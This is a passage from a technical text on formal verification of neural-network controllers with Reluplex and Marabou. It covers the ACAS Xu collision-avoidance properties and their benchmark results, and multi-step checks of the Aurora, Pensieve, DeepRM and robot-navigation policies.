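φ5 requires a strong right turn when an intruder is close and slightly to the left. φ9 requires a strong left turn away from an intruder on the right, even though the system has just advised a weak right turn. φ6 and φ10 require the network to leave the aircraft alone when the intruder is far away. φ8 concerns an intruder behind and to the right that flies in almost the same direction. If the system has already advised a weak left turn, it may continue that turn or end it, but it may not advise anything else.

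The verbal descriptions of some properties are much broader than the input ranges that define them. Katz and colleagues describe φ6 as requiring a "clear of conflict" advisory whenever the intruder is sufficiently far away. But its ranges include only intruders that are at least 40 degrees off the aircraft's nose and whose heading is within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite the aircraft's. A proof of φ6 therefore doesn't cover a distant intruder that crosses the aircraft's path at a right angle.

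### φ3 as a query

In words, φ3 requires that clear of conflict must not win if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the own aircraft. To turn this sentence into a query, the user first has to choose numbers for "directly ahead" and "moving towards". Katz and colleagues took "directly ahead" to mean within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of the nose, and "moving towards" to mean a relative heading of at least 3.10, which is within 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite. They also limited the distance and the speeds. Where their definition gives only a lower limit, the upper limits below are π for the angle and, for the speeds, the 1,200 feet per second used in φ7:

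- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
- 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π
- 980 ≤ own speed ≤ 1,200
- 960 ≤ intruder speed ≤ 1,200

Next comes the output. Let c be the score of clear of conflict, and let WL, WR, SL and SR be the scores of the weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns. Clear of conflict fails to win if at least one other score is lower:

WL < c or WR < c or SL < c or SR < c.

The query has to describe a violation, so the user negates this condition. None of the four scores may then be lower than c:

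c ≤ WL and c ≤ WR and c ≤ SL and c ≤ SR.

The complete query contains the five input ranges, the equations and ReLU constraints of one network, and these four inequalities. Scores of c = 10, WL = 12, WR = 15, SL = 11 and SR = 14 would satisfy the inequalities, so an input in the region that produced them would be a counterexample. UNSAT means that at every input in the region, at least one turn beats clear of conflict. The user repeats the query for each of the 42 networks.

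φ3 covers only half of the nearly head-on encounters because it includes only positive values of ψ. An intruder whose heading is 2 degrees away from exactly opposite has ψ = 3.107 if it deviates to one side and ψ = −3.107 if it deviates to the other. A second query with −π ≤ ψ ≤ −3.10 would cover the rest. If φ7's ranges stand for the full input space, φ3 covers only about one part in 40 million of it.

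### How the output rule determines the number of queries

A Reluplex query joins all its constraints with "and". Negating a rule changes each "or" to "and" and each "and" to "or", so a rule that is simple to state can require several queries.

For φ5, strong right must win, which means that SR must be lower than each of the other four scores. A violation needs only one of them to be at least as low:

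c ≤ SR or WL ≤ SR or WR ≤ SR or SL ≤ SR.

The user therefore runs four queries with the same input ranges and a different inequality in each. φ5 holds only if all four are UNSAT. A single SAT answer refutes it. If three queries are UNSAT and the fourth times out, the property remains undecided.

φ7 forbids two advisories. It fails if strong left wins or if strong right wins, so it takes two queries, each with four inequalities like those of φ3. φ8 allows two advisories to win, so a violation requires some other advisory to beat both of them. For weak right, the inequalities are WR ≤ c and WR ≤ WL. Strong left and strong right need similar pairs, which makes three queries.

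| Property | What a violation requires | Queries per network | Output inequalities in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Clear of conflict scores above 1,500 | 1 | 1 |
| φ2 | Clear of conflict has the highest score | 1 | 4 |
| φ3, φ4 | Clear of conflict wins | 1 | 4 |
| φ7 | One of two forbidden advisories wins | 2 | 4 |
| φ8 | One of three advisories beats both permitted ones | 3 | 2 |
| φ5, φ9, φ10 | One of four advisories beats the required one | 4 | 1 |
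| φ6 | The same, in either of two input regions | 8 | 1 |

φ6 needs eight queries because its input region has two parts as well, one on each side of the aircraft. The user could instead run four queries on one large region with θ from −π to π. Four UNSAT answers would still prove φ6, since the large region contains both parts. But a counterexample might have the intruder straight ahead, where φ6 does not apply.

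Ties also need care, because Reluplex accepts ≤ but not <. They cause no problem in φ3, which forbids clear of conflict from having the lowest score, even jointly. In φ5, however, the query c ≤ SR also accepts c = SR, where strong right ties with clear of conflict for the lowest score and the property still holds. UNSAT remains a valid proof, but the user should check the scores in any counterexample for a tie.

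Newer solvers can handle this division themselves. Marabou accepts disjunctions, so all of φ5 can go into one query. The file format of the field's annual competition also allows disjunctions in both the input and output conditions. Separate queries are still useful because they can run in parallel and their answers show which wrong advisories are possible.

### Results in 2017 and 2026

In 2017 Katz and colleagues reached an answer for all but five property-network pairs. The times in the table are totals over the networks with an answer.

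| Property | Result in 2017 | Time in 2017 | Result in 2026, same networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Proved on 41, timeout on 4 | 110 hours | Proved on 45 |
| φ2 | Violated on 35, proved on 1 | 23 hours | Violated on 34, proved on 2 |
| φ3 | Proved on 42 | 7.8 hours | Proved on 42 |
| φ4 | Proved on 42 | 3.5 hours | Proved on 42 |
| φ5 | Proved | 5.4 hours | Proved |
| φ6 | Proved | 50 hours | Proved |
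| φ7 | Timeout | – | Violated |
| φ8 | Violated | 11 hours | Violated |
| φ9 | Proved | 28 hours | Proved |
| φ10 | Proved | 5.5 hours | Proved |

Verification time depended heavily on the region. φ3 and φ4 cover small regions and took an average of 11 and 5 minutes per network, respectively. φ1 covers every direction and heading, and its 41 proofs took an average of 2.7 hours each. Reluplex could not verify φ7, which covers the largest region. The proofs of φ1 required about 1.5 million case splits in total, or 37,000 per network, a negligible fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of ReLU phases.

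The 2026 results come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition's version has 186 instances, because it checks φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks, with a time limit of 116 seconds per instance. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved every instance, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The report identifies instances only by number, so the table's breakdown by property assumes they are numbered in order of property and network. The totals fit this assumption.

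PyRAT proved φ1 in under three seconds on every network, including the four on which Reluplex had timed out. For φ7, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. The fastest tool solved the hardest instance in 13 seconds. These times exclude the tools' startup, and all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors, so better algorithms account for only part of the improvement. Still, the ten properties are now too easy to show much about the best tools' limits.

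Marabou finished third out of eight tools in the 2024 competition, which included ACAS Xu among its benchmarks (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). It did not take part in 2026.

Reluplex and the 2026 tools appear to disagree about φ2 on one network. Reluplex found the property violated on 35 of the 36 networks, but the 2026 tools found violations on only 34. For each of the other two, at least five tools proved that no violation exists. Rounding errors in the 2017 implementation or a tie between two scores could explain the difference, but neither publication discusses it. An unsatisfiability proof that a separate program can check would help settle such disagreements.

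### Acceptable violations and a real defect

A counterexample proves that the network violates the rule, but someone still has to decide whether the network or the rule is wrong. Katz and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about φ2 and φ8.

φ2 looks like a very modest requirement. When a slow intruder is 17 km away, keeping course should not be the worst of the five options. Nevertheless, almost every network violated it. Katz and colleagues considered this acceptable because the networks strongly prefer to repeat their previous advisory. If the previous advisory was a turn, a network may continue to advise turning even when the intruder is far away. The cost is an unnecessary turn, not a higher risk of collision with a distant aircraft.

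If this behaviour is acceptable, φ2 was the wrong rule. It describes what a sensible system would do if it considered each moment separately, but this system also considers its previous advisory. A better rule would make an exception for continuing a turn, or would limit how long a turn may continue after the danger has passed. The second version spans several decisions, so a query about a single decision cannot express it.

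The explanation also seems incomplete, because it covers only the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, for which the previous advisory was always a turn. The competition also checks φ2 on the nine networks whose previous advisory was clear of conflict. If its instances follow the expected order, five of these nine violate φ2, with τ between 1 and 40 seconds. A preference for the previous advisory should favour clear of conflict on these networks, so it cannot explain why clear of conflict ranks last.

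A limit on one score is weak evidence about a network's decisions, as φ1 and φ2 show. The two properties have the same input region, and the 2026 tools proved φ1 on every network. At every counterexample to φ2, clear of conflict therefore scores at most 1,500, the limit in φ1, but it still has the highest of the five scores and so ranks last.

φ8 was a different case because the networks are supposed to reproduce a table. Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither a weak left turn nor clear of conflict, and there the network was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining the network. Here the defect was in the network, and an independent reference confirmed it. The violation of φ7 has had no such review in either publication, so it is unclear whether the strong turn is a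 defect or whether φ7 is too strict for some part of its very large region.

The choice of networks is also part of the specification. Katz and colleagues excluded from φ3 and φ4 the three networks with a previous advisory of clear of conflict and τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds. The competition includes them, and the same reading of its results shows that all three violate both properties. The violations are probably correct behaviour, because the aircraft stay vertically separated for at least a minute and pass each other in less than a second at the speeds in φ3 and within nine seconds at those in φ4.

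### A network with no table to compare against

A network trained by reinforcement learning has no table of correct answers, so its developers cannot settle disagreements in this way. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023) used Marabou to check a collision-avoidance network of this kind that had already flown in a controlled test with two small aeroplanes. In its training simulation, an aircraft similar to a Cessna 208 had to stay at least 2,000 metres from an intruder and then return to its original course. The network received a penalty for coming too close and a reward for returning.

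The network is smaller than those of ACAS Xu. It has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each, and one output, a turn rate between −3 and 3 degrees per second, where positive values mean a right turn. Two features did not fit the constraints that Marabou supported at the time:

- The output passes through a tanh function. Liu and colleagues removed it and converted each limit on the turn rate into a limit on the number that enters tanh. For example, a right turn of at least 1.5 degrees per second is half the maximum, so tanh must output at least 0.5 and its input must be at least 0.549. This conversion is exact because tanh always increases.
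- Some inputs depend on each other. The distance to the planned course equals the distance to the starting point times the sine of the angle to the goal, which is not a linear relation. Liu and colleagues fixed the angle in each query. At 30 degrees, for example, the first distance is simply half the second. An UNSAT answer then holds only for the chosen angle.

Their main check concerned the 2,000-metre limit. Suppose the intruder is exactly 2,000 metres away. The network should not choose a turn that reduces the distance if another turn would avoid this. The rate at which the distance changes is

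(intruder speed) · cos(β − ψ) − (own speed) · cos(β − t),

where β is the angle to the intruder, ψ is its relative heading and t is the angle through which the own aircraft turns in one second. Cosines are not linear, but if the speeds are equal and both angles in the formula lie between 0 and 180 degrees, the distance shrinks exactly when t is greater than ψ. Marabou can check this comparison.

For example, suppose the intruder is directly to the right (β = 90 degrees), its heading is 1 degree to the right of the own aircraft's, and both fly at 60 metres per second. The distance between them grows if the own aircraft flies straight on, but if the network turns it 2 degrees to the right, the two aircraft approach each other at about 1 metre per second.

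Liu and colleagues considered only relative headings between −3 and 3 degrees, since outside this range the network's choice cannot change whether the distance shrinks. They found violations at every intruder angle they sampled between 0 and 180 degrees. They suggest that the simulation rarely placed the aircraft in these situations, so the network had little chance to learn what to do. The violations do break the requirement, but they are not imminent collisions. By the formula, even at the highest speed in the simulation, the distance between the aircraft shrinks by at most about 7 metres per second as they cross the 2,000-metre limit.

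They also described six critical scenarios and the response they expected in each:

| Scenario | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Head-on approach | Turn |
| Intruder overtakes from behind | Turn |
| Intruder alongside, same direction | Do not turn towards it |
| Intruder alongside, opposite direction | Do not turn towards it |
| Intruder approaches from the right | Turn left |
| Intruder far away | Stay on course, with no strong turn |

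The network met the expectation in only one of the six cases. In the other five, Marabou found inputs for which the network behaved differently. In a separate robustness check, changing the normalised inputs by just 0.02 switched one strong left turn to a right turn, which could make the aircraft swing back and forth.

These failures are stronger evidence than the violations of φ2, because the scenarios require basic manoeuvres in dangerous situations. But the expected responses are still the judgement of three researchers. An overtaking intruder, for example, might pass safely without a turn if its path is far enough to one side. Liu and colleagues suggest retraining with the counterexamples, either as labelled examples, because the correct response is usually clear, or as starting positions for further reinforcement learning.

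### Why correct advisories do not guarantee separation

Even if a network satisfied all ten ACAS Xu properties, the aircraft could still collide. φ3 provides a clear example. Its aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Suppose the network correctly advises a strong turn and the own aircraft begins it immediately. At 980 feet per second, it moves sideways by only

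½ × 980 × 0.0524 × 0.93² ≈ 22 feet

before they meet, where 0.0524 is 3 degrees per second in radians. The useful advisory would have come much earlier, but none of the ten properties requires a turn when the same two aircraft are 10,000 feet apart.

The order of advisories matters too. Each advisory changes the aircraft's course and helps determine which of the 45 networks the system uses next. A left turn followed by an equal right turn puts the aircraft back on its original heading, even if each advisory was reasonable when the system gave it. The result also depends on how quickly the aircraft responds and what the intruder does, and properties of a single output cover neither.

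Rules for single decisions are more demanding when they are derived from the aircraft's motion than when they come from a few situations that an expert selected, as φ1 to φ10 do. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) calculated where each advisory is safe to give and approximated the boundaries of these regions with linear constraints. They then used Reluplex to search for inputs at which a network gives an advisory outside its safe region. The networks reproduced a simplified collision-avoidance policy created for the study, and the search found thousands of unsafe advisories.

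A guarantee for a whole encounter must combine the network with a model of how both aircraft move. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, point out that most work on ACAS Xu checks the networks without such a model. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used Reluplex and a similar tool to bound the networks' outputs, then calculated every way an encounter could develop. He proved that some systems inspired by ACAS X were safe, but only within assumed limits on the aircraft's motion, and looser limits allowed potentially unsafe encounters. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) reports safety guarantees for five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, including the switching between them, in every scenario examined. These proofs used tools other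 than Reluplex and Marabou.

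## Safety and progress over several decisions

A controller makes many decisions in a row, and each action changes the situation the controller faces next. Researchers have used Marabou to check such sequences in controllers for internet traffic, video streaming, computing clusters and a small robot.

### Queries with several network copies

To write a query about several decisions, the user treats the controller and its surroundings as a system that moves from one state to the next. A state holds the values that the network receives as input, such as a robot's sensor readings. A query for k decisions combines:

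- a start condition on the first state
- k copies of the network, one for each decision
- transition constraints between consecutive states
- a condition that describes a bad state

A SAT answer contains every state and action on the way to the bad state. Such queries quickly become hard as k grows, because k copies of a network with n ReLUs have up to 2ᵏⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, compared with up to 2ⁿ for a single copy.

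The environment can often respond to an action in several ways. For example, a computer that sends data faster may or may not lose packets. The transition constraints then allow several next states, and the solver can choose any of them to reach a violation. If the real responses are too complicated to encode exactly, the user can allow extra ones, but then has to check each SAT answer for steps that could never happen.

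For a sequence of decisions, a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, for example that a robot never hits an obstacle. A finite run that reaches a bad state refutes it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the robot reaches its target. A finite run usually cannot refute this, because the good event might still come later. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) therefore search for a loop, a run that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one, because the system could repeat it forever.

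### A two-decision example

The two-neuron network from earlier, with output y = |x|, can serve as a controller. Suppose that x is the state and that the next state is y − 1. The system starts with x between 0 and 1, and any state of 1.5 or more is bad. The query for two decisions is

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ = |x₁| − 1, x₃ = |x₂| − 1, x₃ ≥ 1.5.

The two-decision query contains two copies of the network, and hence four ReLUs. It is UNSAT because x₂ and x₃ both lie between −1 and 0. The shorter query, which requires x₂ ≥ 1.5 after one decision, is also UNSAT. This method, called bounded model checking, finds every violation within k decisions of the start, but the two UNSAT results do not rule out a violation at the third decision.

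To cover runs of any length, k-induction drops the start condition. If a run ever reached a bad state, all the states before the first bad one would be safe. The query therefore describes k decisions that begin anywhere, pass only through safe states and then end in a bad one. For one decision, it is

x₁ ≤ 1.5, x₂ = |x₁| − 1, x₂ ≥ 1.5.

This is satisfiable with x₁ = −2.5, which leads to x₂ = 1.5. The result is inconclusive, because no run from the permitted start reaches −2.5. For two decisions, the query also requires a state that comes before −2.5 (or before some lower number). No such state exists, since |x| − 1 is never below −1, so the query is UNSAT. Together with the bounded checks from the start, this proves that the system never reaches 1.5.

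An invariant gives the same guarantee. It is a condition that every start state meets and every transition preserves, so if no bad state meets it, the system can never reach one. Here −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 is an invariant, because the next state, |x| − 1, then lies between −1 and 0. The narrower range from 0 to 1 also contains all the start states and no bad ones, but it is not an invariant, since 0.5 leads to −0.5. Checking an invariant requires only one copy of the network, but someone has to find the invariant first, and no algorithm can do that for every system.

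The same system can also fail to make progress. Suppose a state of 0.5 or more is good. The system moves from x₁ = 0 to −1 and then back to 0, so it never reaches a good state. The verifier finds this loop when the query requires that x₃ = x₁ and that every state is below 0.5.

| Method | Runs covered by the query | Meaning of UNSAT | Meaning of SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | k decisions from a permitted start | No violation within k decisions, or no loop of that length | A violation, if the transition constraints are exact |
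| k-induction | Any k consecutive decisions | The property holds for runs of any length (a safety property also needs bounded checks from the start) | Inconclusive unless the run begins at a permitted start |
| Invariant | One decision from any state in the proposed region | The region is an invariant | The region is not an invariant, but the property may still hold |

All three methods have gaps. A search for loops misses runs that fail to make progress without ever repeating a state, as when a robot approaches its target in ever smaller steps and never arrives. Proof by k-induction can fail on a true property, however large k is, if unreachable states could lead to a violation after any number of safe steps. For liveness, k-induction looks for k consecutive states, none of them good. UNSAT then proves that the system reaches a good state at least once in every k states, which is stronger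 than eventual progress.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents whiRL 2.0, a tool built on Marabou that alternates between two of these methods. The tool first tries to refute the property with bounded model checking, then tries to prove it with k-induction. If neither succeeds, it increases k by one and repeats both steps.

### Aurora: how fast to send data

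Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) believed their paper, *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, was the first to apply this approach to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Eliyahu and colleagues extended the work with the tool whiRL, the predecessor of whiRL 2.0. Systems that manage computer networks suit the method because their neural networks are small and each input has a clear meaning.

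Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast causes delays and lost packets. For each of its last ten decisions, Aurora's network receives three measurements:

- the latency gradient, which shows whether delays are growing or shrinking
- the latency ratio, which compares the delay with the lowest delay so far
- the sending ratio, which divides the rate at which packets leave by the rate at which they arrive

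A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. The original network used tanh, which Marabou did not support at the time, so Eliyahu and colleagues trained a ReLU version that earned similar rewards. It has one hidden layer of 48 neurons.

Under the transition constraints, each new state keeps nine of the ten previous sets of measurements, shifted by one place, and adds a new set. The new measurements can take any values that the property allows, so the model makes no assumption about how the internet reacts to a change of rate. Any state can also be the starting state, because a congestion controller must work in whatever conditions it encounters.

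The properties concern two situations, excellent conditions and heavy loss. Conditions are excellent if all ten latency gradients are within 0.01 of zero, all latency ratios are between 1 and 1.01, and all sending ratios are exactly 1. Under heavy loss the delays are equally low, but packets leave at least twice as fast as they arrive. Heavy loss with such low delays can happen on links with little room for waiting packets.

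| Situation | Aurora should | whiRL | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Eventually change its rate | No violation for k up to 10 | – |
| Excellent | Eventually raise its rate | Broken at k = 2 | Proved at k = 2 |
| Heavy loss | Lower its rate immediately | Broken at k = 1 | – |
| Heavy loss | Eventually lower its rate | No violation for k up to 8, then timeouts | Proved at k = 5 |

In the counterexample for excellent conditions, Aurora repeatedly lowers its rate until it reaches the minimum, and then stays there. That run does not violate the requirement to change the rate eventually. The requirement is very weak, since the controller counts as stuck only if its output is exactly zero. whiRL also found a case in which Aurora kept its rate the same despite high and fluctuating packet loss.

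The last row of the table shows the advantage of k-induction. Bounded model checking took hours at k = 7 and k = 8, ran out of time after 24 hours at k = 9, and proved nothing about longer loops. With k-induction, Amir and colleagues needed about 4.5 hours at k = 5 and obtained a proof for runs of any length. Both searches allow every start state, so they differ only in that whiRL required the run to form a loop and whiRL 2.0 did not. The proof means that under persistent heavy loss, Aurora lowers its rate at least once in every five decisions. It doesn't limit the other four, so a controller that raised its rate four times and then lowered it slightly would also pass.

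The two papers contradict each other on the second row. A run in which Aurora never raises its rate under excellent conditions would also satisfy the query that whiRL 2.0 found to be UNSAT, at least if the network and limits are the same. Neither paper explains the difference. The liveness properties that whiRL had left open were in the first and last rows, so Amir and colleagues may have proved the first row's property and described it as the second's, but their appendix also requires a positive output. The two studies may instead have used separately trained networks. This property should count as unresolved until someone repeats the check.

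Amir and colleagues also measured how badly the safety property fails. They set an upper limit on the sending ratio and used binary search to find the lowest value from which Aurora always lowers its rate immediately. With an upper limit of 9, the search would first try the range from 5 to 9, then widen it to start at 3 if the query is UNSAT or narrow it to start at 7 if the query is SAT. The search works because narrowing the range can only remove violations. They call these thresholds invariants. The queries use a single copy of the network, but each invariant applies throughout a run because the queries cover every history within the limits.

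In the 2019 study, Kazak and colleagues had searched for a steady state in which another congestion controller, Custard, is the only sender on a link, loses no packets and leaves its rate unchanged. Custard would then keep receiving the same inputs and could waste most of the link's capacity indefinitely. Marabou found no such state, taking about a minute per query. The result rules out Custard getting stuck at one rate, but not looping between two or more rates.

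### Pensieve: which video quality to request

Pensieve chooses the resolution of the next four-second chunk of a streamed video. Its network has 25 inputs, including the amount of video in the viewer's buffer, the number of chunks left, and the download time and throughput of each of the last eight chunks. Download time and throughput are hard to model because their product must equal the size of the chunk, and a product of two variables is not linear.

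Kazak and colleagues avoided the product by fixing the download times in each query. They ran 160 queries for each of two properties, at about 40 seconds per query, and found that Pensieve violated both:

- With a well-filled buffer, one chunk left and fast recent downloads in high resolution, Pensieve should request the highest resolution. In 55 of the counterexamples it requested the lowest.
- With less than four seconds in the buffer and slow recent downloads in low resolution, it should request the lowest resolution.

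One poor choice of resolution matters little to a viewer, so Eliyahu and colleagues checked whole short videos. Their transition constraints shift the download history, reduce the number of remaining chunks by one, and record the resolution the network just requested. Each video starts with one chunk already downloaded at the second-lowest resolution. Because the number of remaining chunks falls at every step, no state can repeat, and a search for loops would find nothing. They therefore searched for k consecutive states, none of them good, and called this bounded liveness.

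For every k from 2 to 8, whiRL found a video of 12 to 36 seconds that Pensieve streamed entirely at the lowest resolution after the first chunk, even though every download was fast. With slow downloads and an almost empty buffer, whiRL found no video in which Pensieve kept requesting more than the lowest resolution. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the training reward caused this difference by penalising interruptions heavily. The second result does not contradict the 2019 study, in which a single request above the lowest resolution counted as a violation.

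Amir and colleagues later reported a proof for slow downloads that covers videos of any length. It needs only one network copy, because the query allows any number of remaining chunks. The assumptions listed in the appendix are narrow, although Amir and colleagues describe them as realistic. The buffer holds exactly four seconds, the previous chunk had the second-lowest resolution, and all eight download times are equal, so the proof doesn't cover a connection whose speed varies from one chunk to the next. The download time takes values from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, and the proof rules out only the highest resolution.

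### DeepRM: which job to start

DeepRM allocates a computing cluster's processors and memory to waiting jobs. Its network receives the current use of each resource, the requirements of up to five queued jobs, and the number of jobs behind them. It then either starts one of these five jobs or waits. In the studies, the cluster has ten units of each resource. A small job uses one unit of each for one time step, and a large job uses all ten units of each for 20 steps.

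The checks covered four situations:

- If the cluster is half full and five small jobs are waiting, DeepRM should start one.
- If the cluster is empty and one large job is waiting, it should start that job.
- If the cluster is full and five small jobs are waiting, it should wait.
- If the cluster is full and five large jobs are waiting, it should wait.

The transition constraints remove a job from the queue once it has started and update the free resources. They did not affect the results, because each violation appeared within a single decision. Kazak and colleagues found that DeepRM satisfied the requirement for the empty cluster and violated the other three. They attributed some of the violations to a design fault that lets many different input values describe the same level of resource use. This feature was meant only for displaying the system's state, but the choice of values could change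 the decision.

Eliyahu and colleagues also report that one property held and three failed. They identify the one that held by the number of the half-full case but describe it as the empty cluster, so it is unclear which they meant.

A later result explains much of this behaviour. Amir and colleagues let the inputs for resource use take any value, a technique known as abstraction. If a query is UNSAT with these inputs left free, it is also UNSAT for every specific level of use. Within seconds, they proved that the network scores "start job 2" above "wait" whenever five identical jobs are waiting. The network therefore never waits in this situation, even when the cluster is full. This is why it meets the half-full requirement but fails the two requirements for a full cluster, so meeting the half-full requirement is not evidence of good scheduling. The 2019 study did find a violation in the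 half-full case. The results may differ because the later studies trained their own version of DeepRM.

### A robot without a map

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained 780 policies, each a separate neural network, to steer a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot 3, to a target. The robot has no map. Its network receives seven distances from laser sensors spaced 30 degrees apart, plus the direction and distance of the target. The network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each, and its output selects one of three actions: move forward 5 cm, turn left 30 degrees or turn right 30 degrees. Every policy reached the target in at least 96% of its training runs, so the success rates gave no reason to reject any of them.

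Three queries concern collisions at the next step. In each, one sensor reports an obstacle within 18.5 cm, either straight ahead, 30 degrees to the left or 30 degrees to the right. The other sensors report at least 20 cm of free space, so the robot could safely turn. A violation occurs if it moves forward anyway, though in some cases the collision follows one step later. Each query needs only one copy of the network because a robot without a map may encounter any combination of readings at any time.

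Progress was harder to specify because, without a map, no constraint can express that the robot eventually reaches the target. Amir and colleagues settled for ruling out loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever. They simplified the transition constraints by setting the angle between neighbouring sensors equal to the turning angle. If the readings from left to right are a₁ to a₇ and the robot turns right, each sensor points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before, so the new readings are a₂ to a₈ and only a₈ is unknown. The direction of the target shifts by 30 degrees and its distance stays the same.

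If the robot now turns left, it faces its original direction and receives its original readings, so a deterministic network will turn it right again, then left, and so on without end. The query for this alternating loop therefore needs two copies of the network, with "right" as the selected action in one and "left" in the other. A full circle takes twelve turns in the same direction, so its query needs twelve copies.

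The six properties and 780 policies gave 4,680 queries. The table shows how many policies from each of the three training algorithms had a violation.

| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 of 260 | 254 of 260 | 197 of 260 |
| Collision, obstacle to the left | 259 of 260 | 255 of 260 | 196 of 260 |
| Collision, obstacle to the right | 258 of 260 | 252 of 260 | 207 of 260 |
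| Alternating loop | 260 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 214 of 259 |
| Endless left turns | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Endless right turns | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

The totals in the last rows are smaller because they leave out queries without an answer. Queries with one copy usually took seconds, those with two took minutes, and those with twelve took hours. About 29% of the twelve-copy queries reached the 12-hour limit.

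752 policies (96%) violated at least one collision property, and 778 (99.7%) violated at least one of the six properties. The two that violated none were both trained with PPO. Tests on a real robot confirmed that policies rejected this way behaved badly.

The two surviving policies may also be faulty. To compare the algorithms fairly, Amir and colleagues counted a collision only if the score for moving forward exceeded the others by a set margin. They chose margins larger than the gap between the two highest scores in 75% of ordinary decisions. The real robot takes the highest-scoring action, however small the lead, so an UNSAT answer doesn't rule out a collision when moving forward leads by less than the margin.

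Amir and colleagues compared Marabou with a gradient-based search, which starts from one input and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that makes a violation more likely. With the same margins, the search found 1,421 collision violations and Marabou found 2,126. The search missed about 12% of violations for Reinforce and more than 40% for the other two algorithms. It ran only once per query, from the centre of the input region. Running it from several starting points might have narrowed the gap, but it still couldn't have proved that no violation exists.

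### Choosing among policies with similar rewards

The robot study used verification mainly to filter policies. Training had produced hundreds that looked equally good, and checking the six properties distinguished them. To choose between the last two, Amir and colleagues used binary search to find the shortest distance to an obstacle ahead at which each policy would still move forward. This distance was about 0.42 metres for one policy and 0.88 metres for the other. The less cautious policy is preferable if both are safe, since it takes shorter routes and can reach targets close to obstacles.

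The filter also showed that more training does not always improve a policy. For each random seed, the researchers had saved five versions of the policy at different stages of training. In 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO, an earlier version satisfied one of the full-circle properties and a later version violated it.

Eliyahu and colleagues saw a different pattern when they checked Aurora and Pensieve during training. The properties that the finished Aurora network satisfied already held after the first of seven training episodes, and the others never held. The property that Pensieve satisfied also held very early in training. Longer training would probably not have repaired the failures, but a different reward might have. Developers can therefore use a list of properties as an acceptance test to decide whether to continue training, change the reward or add a rule that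 overrides the network.

Networks that earn similar rewards can also differ in what they have learned. Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora on the same data, to about the same reward, and compared their counterexamples for heavy loss. Some versions failed only if the highest sending ratio in their history was at least twice the lowest, while for others only the absolute values mattered. A user who expects unstable connections could use this difference to choose between versions.

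### Dependence on the environment model

All these results depend on the transition constraints, which may not match how a real network or room behaves. How serious a mismatch is depends on whether the model allows transitions that cannot occur or excludes some that can.

Eliyahu and colleagues recommend using a model that allows more behavior than the real system, because a proof about the model then still covers that system. Their model of Aurora leaves new measurements unconstrained. Counterexamples from such a model may be unrealistic, but the ones for Aurora seem plausible. Repeatedly lowering the sending rate should not cause packet loss, so network conditions could well remain excellent while the sender slows to its minimum rate.

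The proof for Pensieve has the opposite weakness. It assumes equal download times, which real connections rarely have, so the UNSAT result does not guarantee the property in ordinary use. This makes the proof much less meaningful than the one for Aurora under heavy loss.

Amir and colleagues report that robots whose turning angle differs from the angle between their sensors also enter such loops, and that matching the two angles only makes the query easier to write. Their tests on a real robot support this. The model still assumes that nothing in the room moves and that the sensors return exactly the same readings each time, so in practice a passing person could end a loop.

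Another limit is that the queries always use the most probable action, while Reinforce and PPO produce policies that pick actions at random according to learned probabilities. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows whether such a policy may violate a property, but not how likely a violation is. A policy that sometimes picks another action would eventually leave an alternating loop, so the 214 loops found with PPO may be less harmful in practice.

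In their studies of networked systems, Kazak and colleagues and Eliyahu and colleagues also ask readers to take their negative results "with a grain of salt", because they had replaced activation functions or removed randomness in some of the networks, and because some of the original systems contain rules that override obviously bad actions. A rule against starting jobs on a full cluster, for instance, would hide DeepRM's most obvious fault. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest adding such rules to the transition constraints, so that a query covers the whole system and not just its network. They also concede that limits such as 0.01 for excellent conditions are somewhat arbitrary, and advise users to repeat the query with other values.

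### The state of multi-step verification in 2026

Checking several decisions is much less developed than checking one. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the field into step-wise methods, which examine one decision at a time, and multi-step methods, which examine whole runs. It describes step-wise tools as the most mature and lists Marabou among them, since the solver does not model time and users have to supply the copies of the network and the transitions between steps.

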